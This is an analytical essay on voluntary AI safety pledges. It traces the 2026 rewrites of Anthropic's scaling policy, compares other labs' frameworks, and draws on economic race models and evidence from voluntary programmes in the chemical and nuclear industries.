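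Anthropic had a reason for each of these changes. The three-month schedule had led to rushed tests, for example, and the company thought weapons risk came more from large numbers of people using an unguarded model than from an employee stealing one. It also made additions in the same period, such as thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Still, from 2023 on, the company usually changed fixed rules when they became awkward.

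Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Its most important change was to separate unilateral commitments from industry-wide recommendations, and the more demanding of the old promises became recommendations. The unilateral commitments are fairly modest. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

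The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to replace the pressure that the old thresholds supplied. It is a public list of safety goals, often with target dates, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only "moderate confidence" of meeting the target date of 1 January 2027. On 19 October 2026 it announced that it had completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was about as concrete as voluntary goals get, but Anthropic both set it and judged the result.

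Risk Reports are the other new instrument. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the format. Its case about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, and it includes a section on limitations and a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, of the assessment.

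Under its new policy, Anthropic must say so if it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it finds that the risk from the industry's models is high and goes ahead partly because others are doing the same, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old policy was supposed to prevent that situation.

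Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it a say in who does them. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.4 lowered the minimum number of employees who must see a completely unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to 200. That version was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

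### Was the pause a broken promise?

Besides the collective action problem, which was its main argument, Anthropic gave three more practical reasons in its announcement.

First, the company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a public event that it could show to governments and rivals as a reason to act together. Because of the trouble with testing, it got a long period of uncertainty instead, which was unlikely to persuade them. Second, the US government had done little about AI safety and had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to require were not achievable. Anthropic points to RAND's level 5, which is supposed to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states and which RAND describes as "currently not possible". The company could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to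 meet easily, but it thought that this would defeat the purpose.

GovAI mentions another reason, which is that the old policy gave a company a strong incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean enormous costs or a pause.

Some evidence suggests that this pressure was real. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. One can read this as proof that the old design was distorting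 the company's judgment, or as the company dropping a threshold just before a model crossed it. In Anthropic's favour, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Critics say that Anthropic broke a promise that had led people to trust the company and, in some cases, to choose their careers. The company's own wording supports the critics. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restates the "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and does so without mentioning what competitors might do.

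The defence is that the promise to pause always had an escape clause. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward imminent global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. All this was in a footnote, and GovAI thinks Anthropic let people go on believing that the pause was binding.

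The footnote shows that the promise was never unconditional, but it doesn't fully excuse Anthropic, which never invoked it. The company rewrote the policy before it reached the levels at which a pause might have become necessary, so "withdrawn" is probably more accurate than "broken". The difference is small for anyone who relied on the promise, because a pause commitment only matters when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that time approached.

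GovAI's verdict is mixed, and it became more positive as the two authors studied the new policy. Their first reaction was "rather negative", because without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought that nobody could have ignored a real pause, whereas disclosing high risk in a Risk Report will not have the same effect. Their view improved partly because they had never expected Anthropic to actually pause. They saw three options for the company: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly and offer something else. They prefer the third because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company won't follow.

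That argument is persuasive about the pause, but it doesn't explain why the replacement had to be so weak. GovAI suggests several promises Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level. It also argues that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was at the time, and it worries that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

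Anthropic's chief executive has since made a promise that resembles the old one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause on AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop", but he attaches no threshold or test to this promise.

### The first big threshold under the new policy

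The automation of AI research has already seriously tested the new policy. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is probably the cause.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, the computing power behind a model and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

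In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR checked this part of the report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. With this much uncertainty, a threshold that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not very useful.

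On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecast for future models and the general pace of its work, not on anything its current models had shown. The policy allows this, and Zinner points out a good reason for it. By the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already over. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing it. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

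Now that Anthropic has met the threshold, it plans to do more ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for signs of trouble. It also plans to examine its models' behaviour systematically and publish Risk Reports on all this work, with outside review. The plan does not require Anthropic to slow down.

It is unclear whether the two promises to delay now apply. They cover "highly capable" models, which include any model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met, but the day before the filing it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Even if the models are covered, the first promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know.

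### How other companies' frameworks differ

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow the same basic plan of thresholds and safeguards. The comparison below uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so later editions may differ in some details.

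| Company | Test for biological weapons | When it stops | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher threshold for new weapons | Promises to delay only "highly capable" models, in two situations that depend on competitors | May go ahead because rivals pose similar risks, if the board and the Trust approve |
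| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": meaningful help to a novice with a known threat. "Critical": help to an expert with a new one, or a model that can do the whole job itself | No release at "High" without sufficient safeguards; no further development at "Critical" until it has set a standard for safeguards | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
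| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm | No general release until an internal body accepts the case that the risk is acceptable | May adopt some measures only if other developers do |
| Meta (February 2025) | Whether the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack | Stops development at the top tier of risk; withholds release at the next | Part of the test itself, through the word "uniquely" |
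| xAI (August 2025) | Whether the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | May shut a system down temporarily if running it makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Weighs benefits against risks in general |

On paper, OpenAI and Meta made stronger promises to stop than Anthropic makes now, because both named a level at which they would halt development itself. But both also gave themselves ways out. OpenAI could use its clause about rivals only if it confirmed that the risk had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are more demanding than the footnote in the second version of Anthropic's framework, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them.

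Meta doesn't need a separate clause, because its top tier depends on whether a model uniquely enables a harm. If a rival has already released a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a new Meta model with the same ability may fall below that tier without any announcement. Google DeepMind was describing some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry before Anthropic did, so version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework looks more like Anthropic joining industry practice than breaking with it.

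xAI is the odd one out because it gives an actual number. Anyone can understand "fewer than 1 in 20", and the company can't easily argue about whether it has met it. But the number measures how often the model refuses, not how much it knows. It also depends on who is asking and how hard they try, since a model that turns away 19 plain requests may give in to a clever one.

### What the frameworks score on paper

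SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it based on how other safety-critical industries manage risk. The best framework earned about a third of the marks, and the weakest earned less than a tenth. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would earn slightly more than half.

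That last result is the most useful because it shows that even the top company could improve considerably by copying its peers. A company can also write a clearer procedure without needing its competitors to do the same. Nearly half of the marks are for things that no company has put fully into writing. The scores depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights, and another assessor might score more generously, but only a very different scheme would turn scores like these into good ones.

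The scores cover only what companies have written, and in practice a company can do more or less than its framework requires. Anthropic, for instance, began piloting outside review before its policy required any review. But in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe. The second is more worrying, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, and nobody could have discovered the lapse by reading the policy.

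## Why a company would keep a promise that nobody can enforce

A company may have reasons to keep its word even without a legal penalty for breaking it. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, divide these reasons into market and political motives. A company has a market motive when customers, workers and investors reward responsible behavior, and a political motive when it hopes to prevent or shape a law.

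### What could hold a company to its word

Most of the market motives depend on reputation. If people learn that a company broke one promise, they will trust its next one less. But a broken promise can be hard to detect, because a weak test looks much like a thorough one from the outside.

Staff are better placed than outsiders to notice a breach, and skilled researchers can leave for a rival. Anthropic's critics say that its promise to pause influenced some people's career choices, so withdrawing it probably harmed the company, though evidently not enough to deter it.

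Customers care most about failures that hurt them, such as a model that leaks their data. A hospital gains almost nothing from buying a model with safeguards against biological weapons, because an epidemic would reach it whichever model it bought. Customer pressure is therefore weakest for the severe risks that the main pledges address. Investors have reasons both to support and to oppose keeping the pledges, since they could lose money from a scandal or from falling behind a competitor.

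Liability gives a pledge some indirect legal force. If someone harmed by a model sues, the company's failure to take a precaution it had promised could help show that it was careless. This is a weak deterrent against catastrophe, because the damages could far exceed what the company owns.

The remaining force is the legislative threat, the prospect that a legislature will impose rules if companies don't act by themselves. In their model, Fleckinger and Glachant count only the effort a company makes beyond what pays for itself. Market motives explain the effort that does pay for itself, and a company hardly needs to promise it. Any further effort costs more than it earns, so the company needs another reason to make it, which is why the legislative threat matters so much.

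Competition works against all of these forces, because care takes time and money that a rival may be spending on speed.

### A promise as the cheaper alternative to a law

Economists studying pollution worked out the effect of a legislative threat. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) gives the basic model, in which a regulator and a company try to agree on how much the company will clean up. If they fail, the legislature may pass a law that forces the company to clean up. The company accepts a voluntary standard if meeting it costs no more than the expected cost of the law, which is the cost of complying multiplied by the probability that the law passes.

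As an example with invented numbers, suppose the cost of safety work is the square of the effort. A law requiring an effort of 10 would then cost the company 100. If the law has a 0.2 chance of passing, its expected cost is 20, and the company will accept any voluntary effort up to the square root of 20, about 4.5.

| Chance that the law passes | Expected cost of the law | Most effort the company accepts | Average effort if everyone waits for the law |
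|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 8.9 | 8 |

The company will accept more effort than the law would produce on average because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. It would rather do a moderate amount for certain than gamble between doing nothing and doing 10 units. The government also gains from certainty and avoids the trouble of passing a law. This is why Segerson and Miceli find that a deal that suits both sides always exists when there is only one company. If the law is likely enough to pass, the deal can reach the level of effort that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

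The third column gives only the upper limit. With a 0.2 chance of a law, a government that cares about average effort would be better off with anything above 2, so the two sides could settle anywhere between 2 and 4.5. A government that negotiates badly will end up near the bottom of that range.

### Acting early to weaken the threat

In the basic model, the chance of a law is fixed. Fleckinger and Glachant let the government raise it by working harder, for example by gathering evidence and persuading legislators. They also let the company move first.

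A company that does some of the work early can lower the standard the government is able to get in a deal, because a law would then achieve less and the government has less reason to fight for one. In the example, suppose the company makes an effort of 3 before talks begin, and the chance of a law then falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the company refuses a deal, it now has a 0.4 chance of a cost of 100 and a 0.6 chance of a cost of only the 9 it has already spent. Its expected cost is about 45, so the highest effort it will agree to is 6.7 instead of 8.9.

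In the model, early action makes society worse off whenever the government later negotiates a voluntary agreement, and a company acts early only if it expects the government to be a tough negotiator. If the government can't make agreements and has to legislate, early action makes society better off, since some of the work gets done even if the law fails. These results assume that the government can influence whether a law passes. If it can influence only how strict the law is, early action doesn't change society's welfare.

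The history of AI pledges fits the harmful sequence well. Companies wrote safety frameworks before governments asked for them, and were already taking some of the steps in the White House Accord when they signed it. This doesn't show that they acted to avoid a law, because a company sincerely worried about its AI systems would have done the same things in the same order. Early efforts may also help a government write a better law, a benefit that the model leaves out.

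### Signing without meaning to comply

So far we have assumed that the company keeps whatever deal it makes. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) drops that assumption, because almost no voluntary agreements with polluters are legally binding. If a company cheats, the government can punish it only by going back to the legislature, which takes time. The company therefore compares the cost of keeping its promise now with the cost of a law later, including what it would spend on lobbying.

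In the example with a 0.8 chance of a law, the company would promise an effort of 8.9, which costs 80. Suppose that breaking the promise would bring back the same 0.8 chance of a law, but only after several years, and that the company counts costs that far off at half their value. Leaving lobbying aside, breaking the promise would cost it the equivalent of 40 today, so it would keep a promise of effort up to about 6.3 and break anything stricter.

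Glachant also concludes that a company in this position is willing to sign any agreement, however strict, because signing delays the law even if the company never complies. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that they will comply.

*Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, the published version of the research, finds that a non-binding agreement can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side heavily discounts the future. If companies can easily weaken a law, a pledge can achieve less and still be better than that law. But a weakened law is also a milder punishment for breaking the pledge, so it deters only a company that cares enough about the future.

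### Letting someone else keep the promise

An AI law would normally apply to a whole industry, so one company's good conduct can protect its competitors from it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax if the firms don't get there voluntarily. These are the profits, with the first firm's listed first:

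| | Second firm joins | Second firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm joins** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **First firm stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If one firm joins, the other does best by staying out and keeping its full 100. The firm that joined has to make the whole cut, but it still earns 84, which is better than the 64 it would earn under the tax. So the government probably meets its target with only one firm making cuts.

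The example gives reason for optimism about reducing pollution, because one firm can make up for another by cutting more. AI developers can't offset each other's severe risks in this way. If one developer releases a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, extra care by its rival does not remove the danger.

A government could stop firms from free riding by threatening to legislate unless every frontier developer took part. A firm that stayed out would then earn 64 instead of 100, so each would have a good reason to join as long as it expected the other to. The White House did the opposite in 2026 when it went ahead with the Accord without Microsoft and Amazon.

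### A race in which safety loses

In the example of one company facing a law, the burden of effort is the same whatever other companies do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) quantifies the collective action problem among AI developers, where the main disadvantage of taking care is losing to a rival.

Two teams race for a decisive lead in some field of AI. The winner gets a prize, B, which the teams share if they finish together. Skipping precautions raises a team's speed from 1 to s, but with probability p the team suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Teams also earn a little each round, and precautions cost a little, but neither amount matters much if the race is short and the prize is huge.

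Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and carries a 0.5 chance of disaster. The model averages payoffs over time, so a prize counts for 1.5 times as much to a team that wins it 1.5 times as fast. Ignoring the small terms, a team's payoff is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 0.5B | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 0.75B | 0.375B |

Both teams would rather both be safe (top left) than both cut corners (bottom right). But a team with a safe rival gets 0.75B by cutting corners instead of 0.5B, and a team with an unsafe rival gets 0.375B instead of nothing. Each team therefore cuts corners whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 0.375B instead of the 0.5B they would get if both were safe.

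This trap exists only if unsafe development is dangerous enough to leave both teams worse off than if both were safe. Two safe teams get B/2 each, and two unsafe teams get s(1 − p)B/2 each, so s(1 − p) must be less than 1, which means that p must be above 1 − 1/s.

In the model, teams copy whatever has been doing well, which is not necessarily what is better for both. If half of all teams are safe and half are unsafe, a safe team averages B/4, because it shares the prize with safe rivals and loses to unsafe ones. An unsafe team averages 3s(1 − p)B/4. Safety spreads only when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

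With s at 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78:

- Below 0.33, both teams do better by taking the risk, and they take it.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, both would do better if both were safe, but they choose to be unsafe.
- Above 0.78, the risk is so high that they choose safety without any outside pressure.

A commitment could help in the middle range, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. A plain promise might be enough in the part of this zone where the probability of disaster is above about 0.67. There, a team that faces a safe rival earns less than 0.5B by cutting corners, so it would stay safe if it could trust the other team to do the same. Below 0.67, trust makes things worse, because a team that believes its rival's promise loses the race.

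More competitors widen the trap, because it becomes more likely that at least one team will cut corners and win. With five teams, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94.

### Do people behave like this?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of the race online. Each person played a company against one rival and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more right away. It also raised the player's chance of losing everything after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

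In a planned comparison, the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the unsafe option. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices, but their rival's last move did. When two players were level and one had just chosen the safe option, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80%. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

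Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The participants were also online volunteers playing for small sums, whose situation is very different from that of a company's board. Still, the results suggest that a pledge's effect may depend largely on what rivals can see. If developers respond more to each other's last move than to the danger, a visible breach could quickly lead others to break their pledges, and keeping a promise would not reassure rivals who couldn't see that it was being kept.

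### Free to join, punished for cheating

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the race model. Before the race starts, each team decides whether to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A team that refuses can cut corners without punishment. A team that commits and then cuts corners is slowed down as punishment, either by its rival, which also loses some speed by punishing it, or by an outside institution.

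In this model, teams choose whether to commit to safety, but those that commit are punished if they break the promise. When the probability of disaster is 0.5, a team that refuses to commit leads its rival to cut corners too, and each gets 0.375B. If both commit and keep their word, each gets 0.5B, so committing is better as long as teams gain nothing by cheating. In the main version of the model, punishment cuts a cheating team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team, so it can no longer win.

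If the chance of disaster is only 0.2, two unsafe teams get 0.6B each, which is more than the 0.5B they would get by being safe. They decline to commit, and nobody punishes them. A rule that punished all unsafe development would have stopped them.

The paper's main finding builds on this. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises it by comparing three arrangements. With no rules, teams cut corners throughout the dilemma zone. Punishing everyone reduces that but also suppresses risks worth taking. Punishing only teams that break a commitment makes the dilemma zone much safer without suppressing those worthwhile risks. The regulator also doesn't need to know in advance how dangerous a technology is, because the teams' decisions about whether to join the commitment reveal which kind of race they are in.

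The result depends on the punishment. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher too much, some teams commit, cheat and get away with it.

### How well the model fits AI pledges

The paper offers less support for voluntary AI commitments than its title suggests, because its model depends on a penalty for breaking a commitment and the main joint pledges have none. Without a penalty, a team in the example that commits and then cheats a rival that acts safely gets 0.75B, and the promise has changed nothing. The arrangement in the model is closer to a contract than to a voluntary pledge, and Han and colleagues suggest that companies could use legal contracts to enforce it.

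Anthropic's conditional promises to delay do match another part of the model, in which a team refuses to be careful alone. The conditions protect Anthropic from being the safe team that gets nothing, but they don't stop anyone from cheating.

The model also simplifies the race in ways that matter:

Han and colleagues studied commitments between two teams, which need only two signatures. There are more than two frontier developers, and some are in rival countries. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more teams but left commitments among many teams to later research.

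In a long race, a company's earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, so speed loses its importance. The chance that others discover unsafe work in each round matters far more than in a short race. Teams can even be more careful than is good for them, which reverses the dilemma. AI developers earn money from each model while hoping for a decisive lead, so the real race is probably a mixture of the two.

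The model's most serious simplification is that a disaster harms only the team that races, so "better for both" means better for the two teams and ignores everyone else. In a version tested in the 2019 paper, a disaster also hurts the other team, and the boundaries in a short race stay the same, but that version still leaves out the public. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, safety would be better for everyone at any disaster probability above about 3%, rather than 33%. Most of the "worthwhile" risks that voluntary commitments leave alone would no longer be worthwhile, and the case for punishing companies that refuse to join would be much stronger.

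In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, a disaster hurts everyone. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and as more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though the one that reaches AGI can expect to lose more than it gains. A company that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026).

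This model gives more reason for hope about what one careful company can achieve. If it can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals feel less pressure and should slow down too. That is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace. The disagreement is partly about how rivals respond, which reasoning alone cannot settle. But the model assumes a commitment that rivals can rely on, and a policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes gives them little reason to slow down.

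### When the threat of law rises or falls

A company that sees a pledge as a less burdensome alternative to a law should make weaker promises as legislation becomes less likely. In the example, if the chance of legislation falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the most effort the company will accept drops from 8.9 to 4.5. We would then expect new pledges to require less and companies to start rewriting old ones. The weaker promises of 2026, in Anthropic's rewritten policy and in the Accord, fit this prediction because they came at a time of federal inaction. But competition had also increased by then and could have had the same effect.

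A growing threat of legislation should lead more companies to sign up to stricter promises and make them more reluctant to break the ones they have already made. It also gives them more reason to act early to weaken the threat. When many new pledges appear just as a bill gains support, the threat may be working, or companies may be trying to remove it. The bill's later progress is a better guide to which is happening than the wording of the pledges.

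In a race, the threat of a law matters much less unless it changes what a company gains by cheating. At a disaster probability of 0.5, a team gains a quarter of the prize by cheating while its rival acts safely. A future law that bound all companies equally would burden the cheat no more than its rival, so it would barely deter cheating now. A penalty on a company that broke its promise could work, but only if its expected cost exceeded a quarter of the prize. If the prize is a lead in one of the world's most valuable industries, an ordinary fine is far too small. Small changes in the chance of a law should then have little effect on what companies do, though they may affect how companies word their pledges.

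Companies also have opposite attitudes to law under the two approaches. In the pollution models, a law is a cost that a company hopes to avoid. In a race, a company may welcome common rules because they stop rivals from gaining by cutting corners. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation, even if they are not public-spirited. A company's lobbying can therefore help to reveal its motives. A company worried mainly about its rivals should want its promises written into a law that binds them all, while one that mainly wants to avoid the cost of a law will offer its promises as proof that no law is needed.

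## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

In the economic models of pollution deals and AI races, a company keeps a burdensome promise only if breaking it would leave the company worse off. Other industries have run voluntary programmes with and without that pressure, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The most useful American cases are Responsible Care in the chemical industry, the government's 33/50 programme on toxic releases, and the nuclear operators' inspection body, INPO.

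### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency plans. The codes did not specify what results companies had to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

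US law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference. However, few companies joined or left in those years, so this test could have missed a real one. Neither test found evidence that the programme helped. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that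 looked only at its own members could have claimed that the programme was a great success.

Because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members in ways that also affected their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this problem by looking at each company's other plants. For example, if local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuaded Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana would join too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme gives a better estimate of how membership affects pollution.

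Their working paper, which covers 1988 to 2001, found no average reduction in pollution per employee and, in a few versions of the analysis, an increase of 7–9% in toxic air pollution per employee. In the published version, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, about four years of the industry's normal progress. But before any adjustment, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for other companies. The finding that membership increased pollution therefore depends heavily on the statistical method. The lack of a clear benefit is more secure, since two quite different methods produced that result.

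The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%, by one method, but only 0.66 by another. A plausible reason for the difference from pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If that is the reason, voluntary AI commitments should work better against failures that hurt the developer than against those that mainly hurt the public.

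King and Lenox hoped that outside verification would fix the programme. From 2005, the programme required members to get certified by independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

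The most likely explanation is that certification did not require any particular level of emissions. Vidovic and colleagues explain that auditors instead checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. By 2002, government rules also covered about three-quarters of the programme's original activities, so certification had less to add.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started this programme in 1991 to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies had to file a plan for reducing their releases when they joined, and more than 82% of participants named specific targets (Innes and Sam, 2008, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*). The EPA offered technical help but could not enforce the targets.

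The EPA invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. They were about one in eight of those invited but accounted for nearly 59% of the releases in 1990.

Releases of the 17 chemicals then fell by more than half between 1990 and 1996, but the programme was not responsible for all of the decline. Participants cut their releases by 59%, but companies that stayed out also cut theirs by 43%. An international treaty on the ozone layer was already phasing out two of the chemicals. The programme also measured progress from 1988, so cuts made before it existed counted towards its goal.

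In Innes and Sam's sample, participants had cut their releases by less than non-participants between 1988 and 1990 (18.5% compared with 35.5%). This contradicts critics' suspicion that companies had joined because they had nearly met the goal already.

To isolate the programme's effect, Innes and Sam first estimated how likely each company was to join, based on factors such as its size and history of government inspections. This let them correct for hidden differences between companies, such as having a manager who chose to join the programme but would have cut pollution without it. They then compared each of 319 manufacturers with itself from 1989 to 1995, allowing for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

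They credit the programme with a total reduction of more than 45% of participants' average 1990 releases, most of it in the first year. That is a surprisingly large effect for an unenforceable promise, and earlier studies give reason to doubt its size. One put the effect below 19%, and another, by Vidovic and Khanna, found that it disappeared after allowing for general trends.

Innes and Sam did allow for such trends, but they measured releases in pounds, not percentages. The average participant released nearly eight times as much as the average non-participant, after weighting for toxicity. If every company had cut by the same percentage, participants would have cut far more pounds, and the model's estimate of the programme's effect could have included some of that difference. The programme may well have worked, but the 45% estimate is probably too high.

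The study's evidence on why companies joined is more useful for AI. A company that had recently faced enforcement action was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Participants later received fewer inspections than would otherwise be expected (a cumulative reduction of 26% or 37% by 1995, depending on the model), and their chance of facing enforcement action fell by 44%. The EPA had officially said that joining would not affect enforcement. It seems that regulators rewarded participants anyway, and that the companies with the most to gain had expected this. Innes and Sam found no sign that companies joined to win over environmentally minded customers.

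### INPO and the nuclear industry

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

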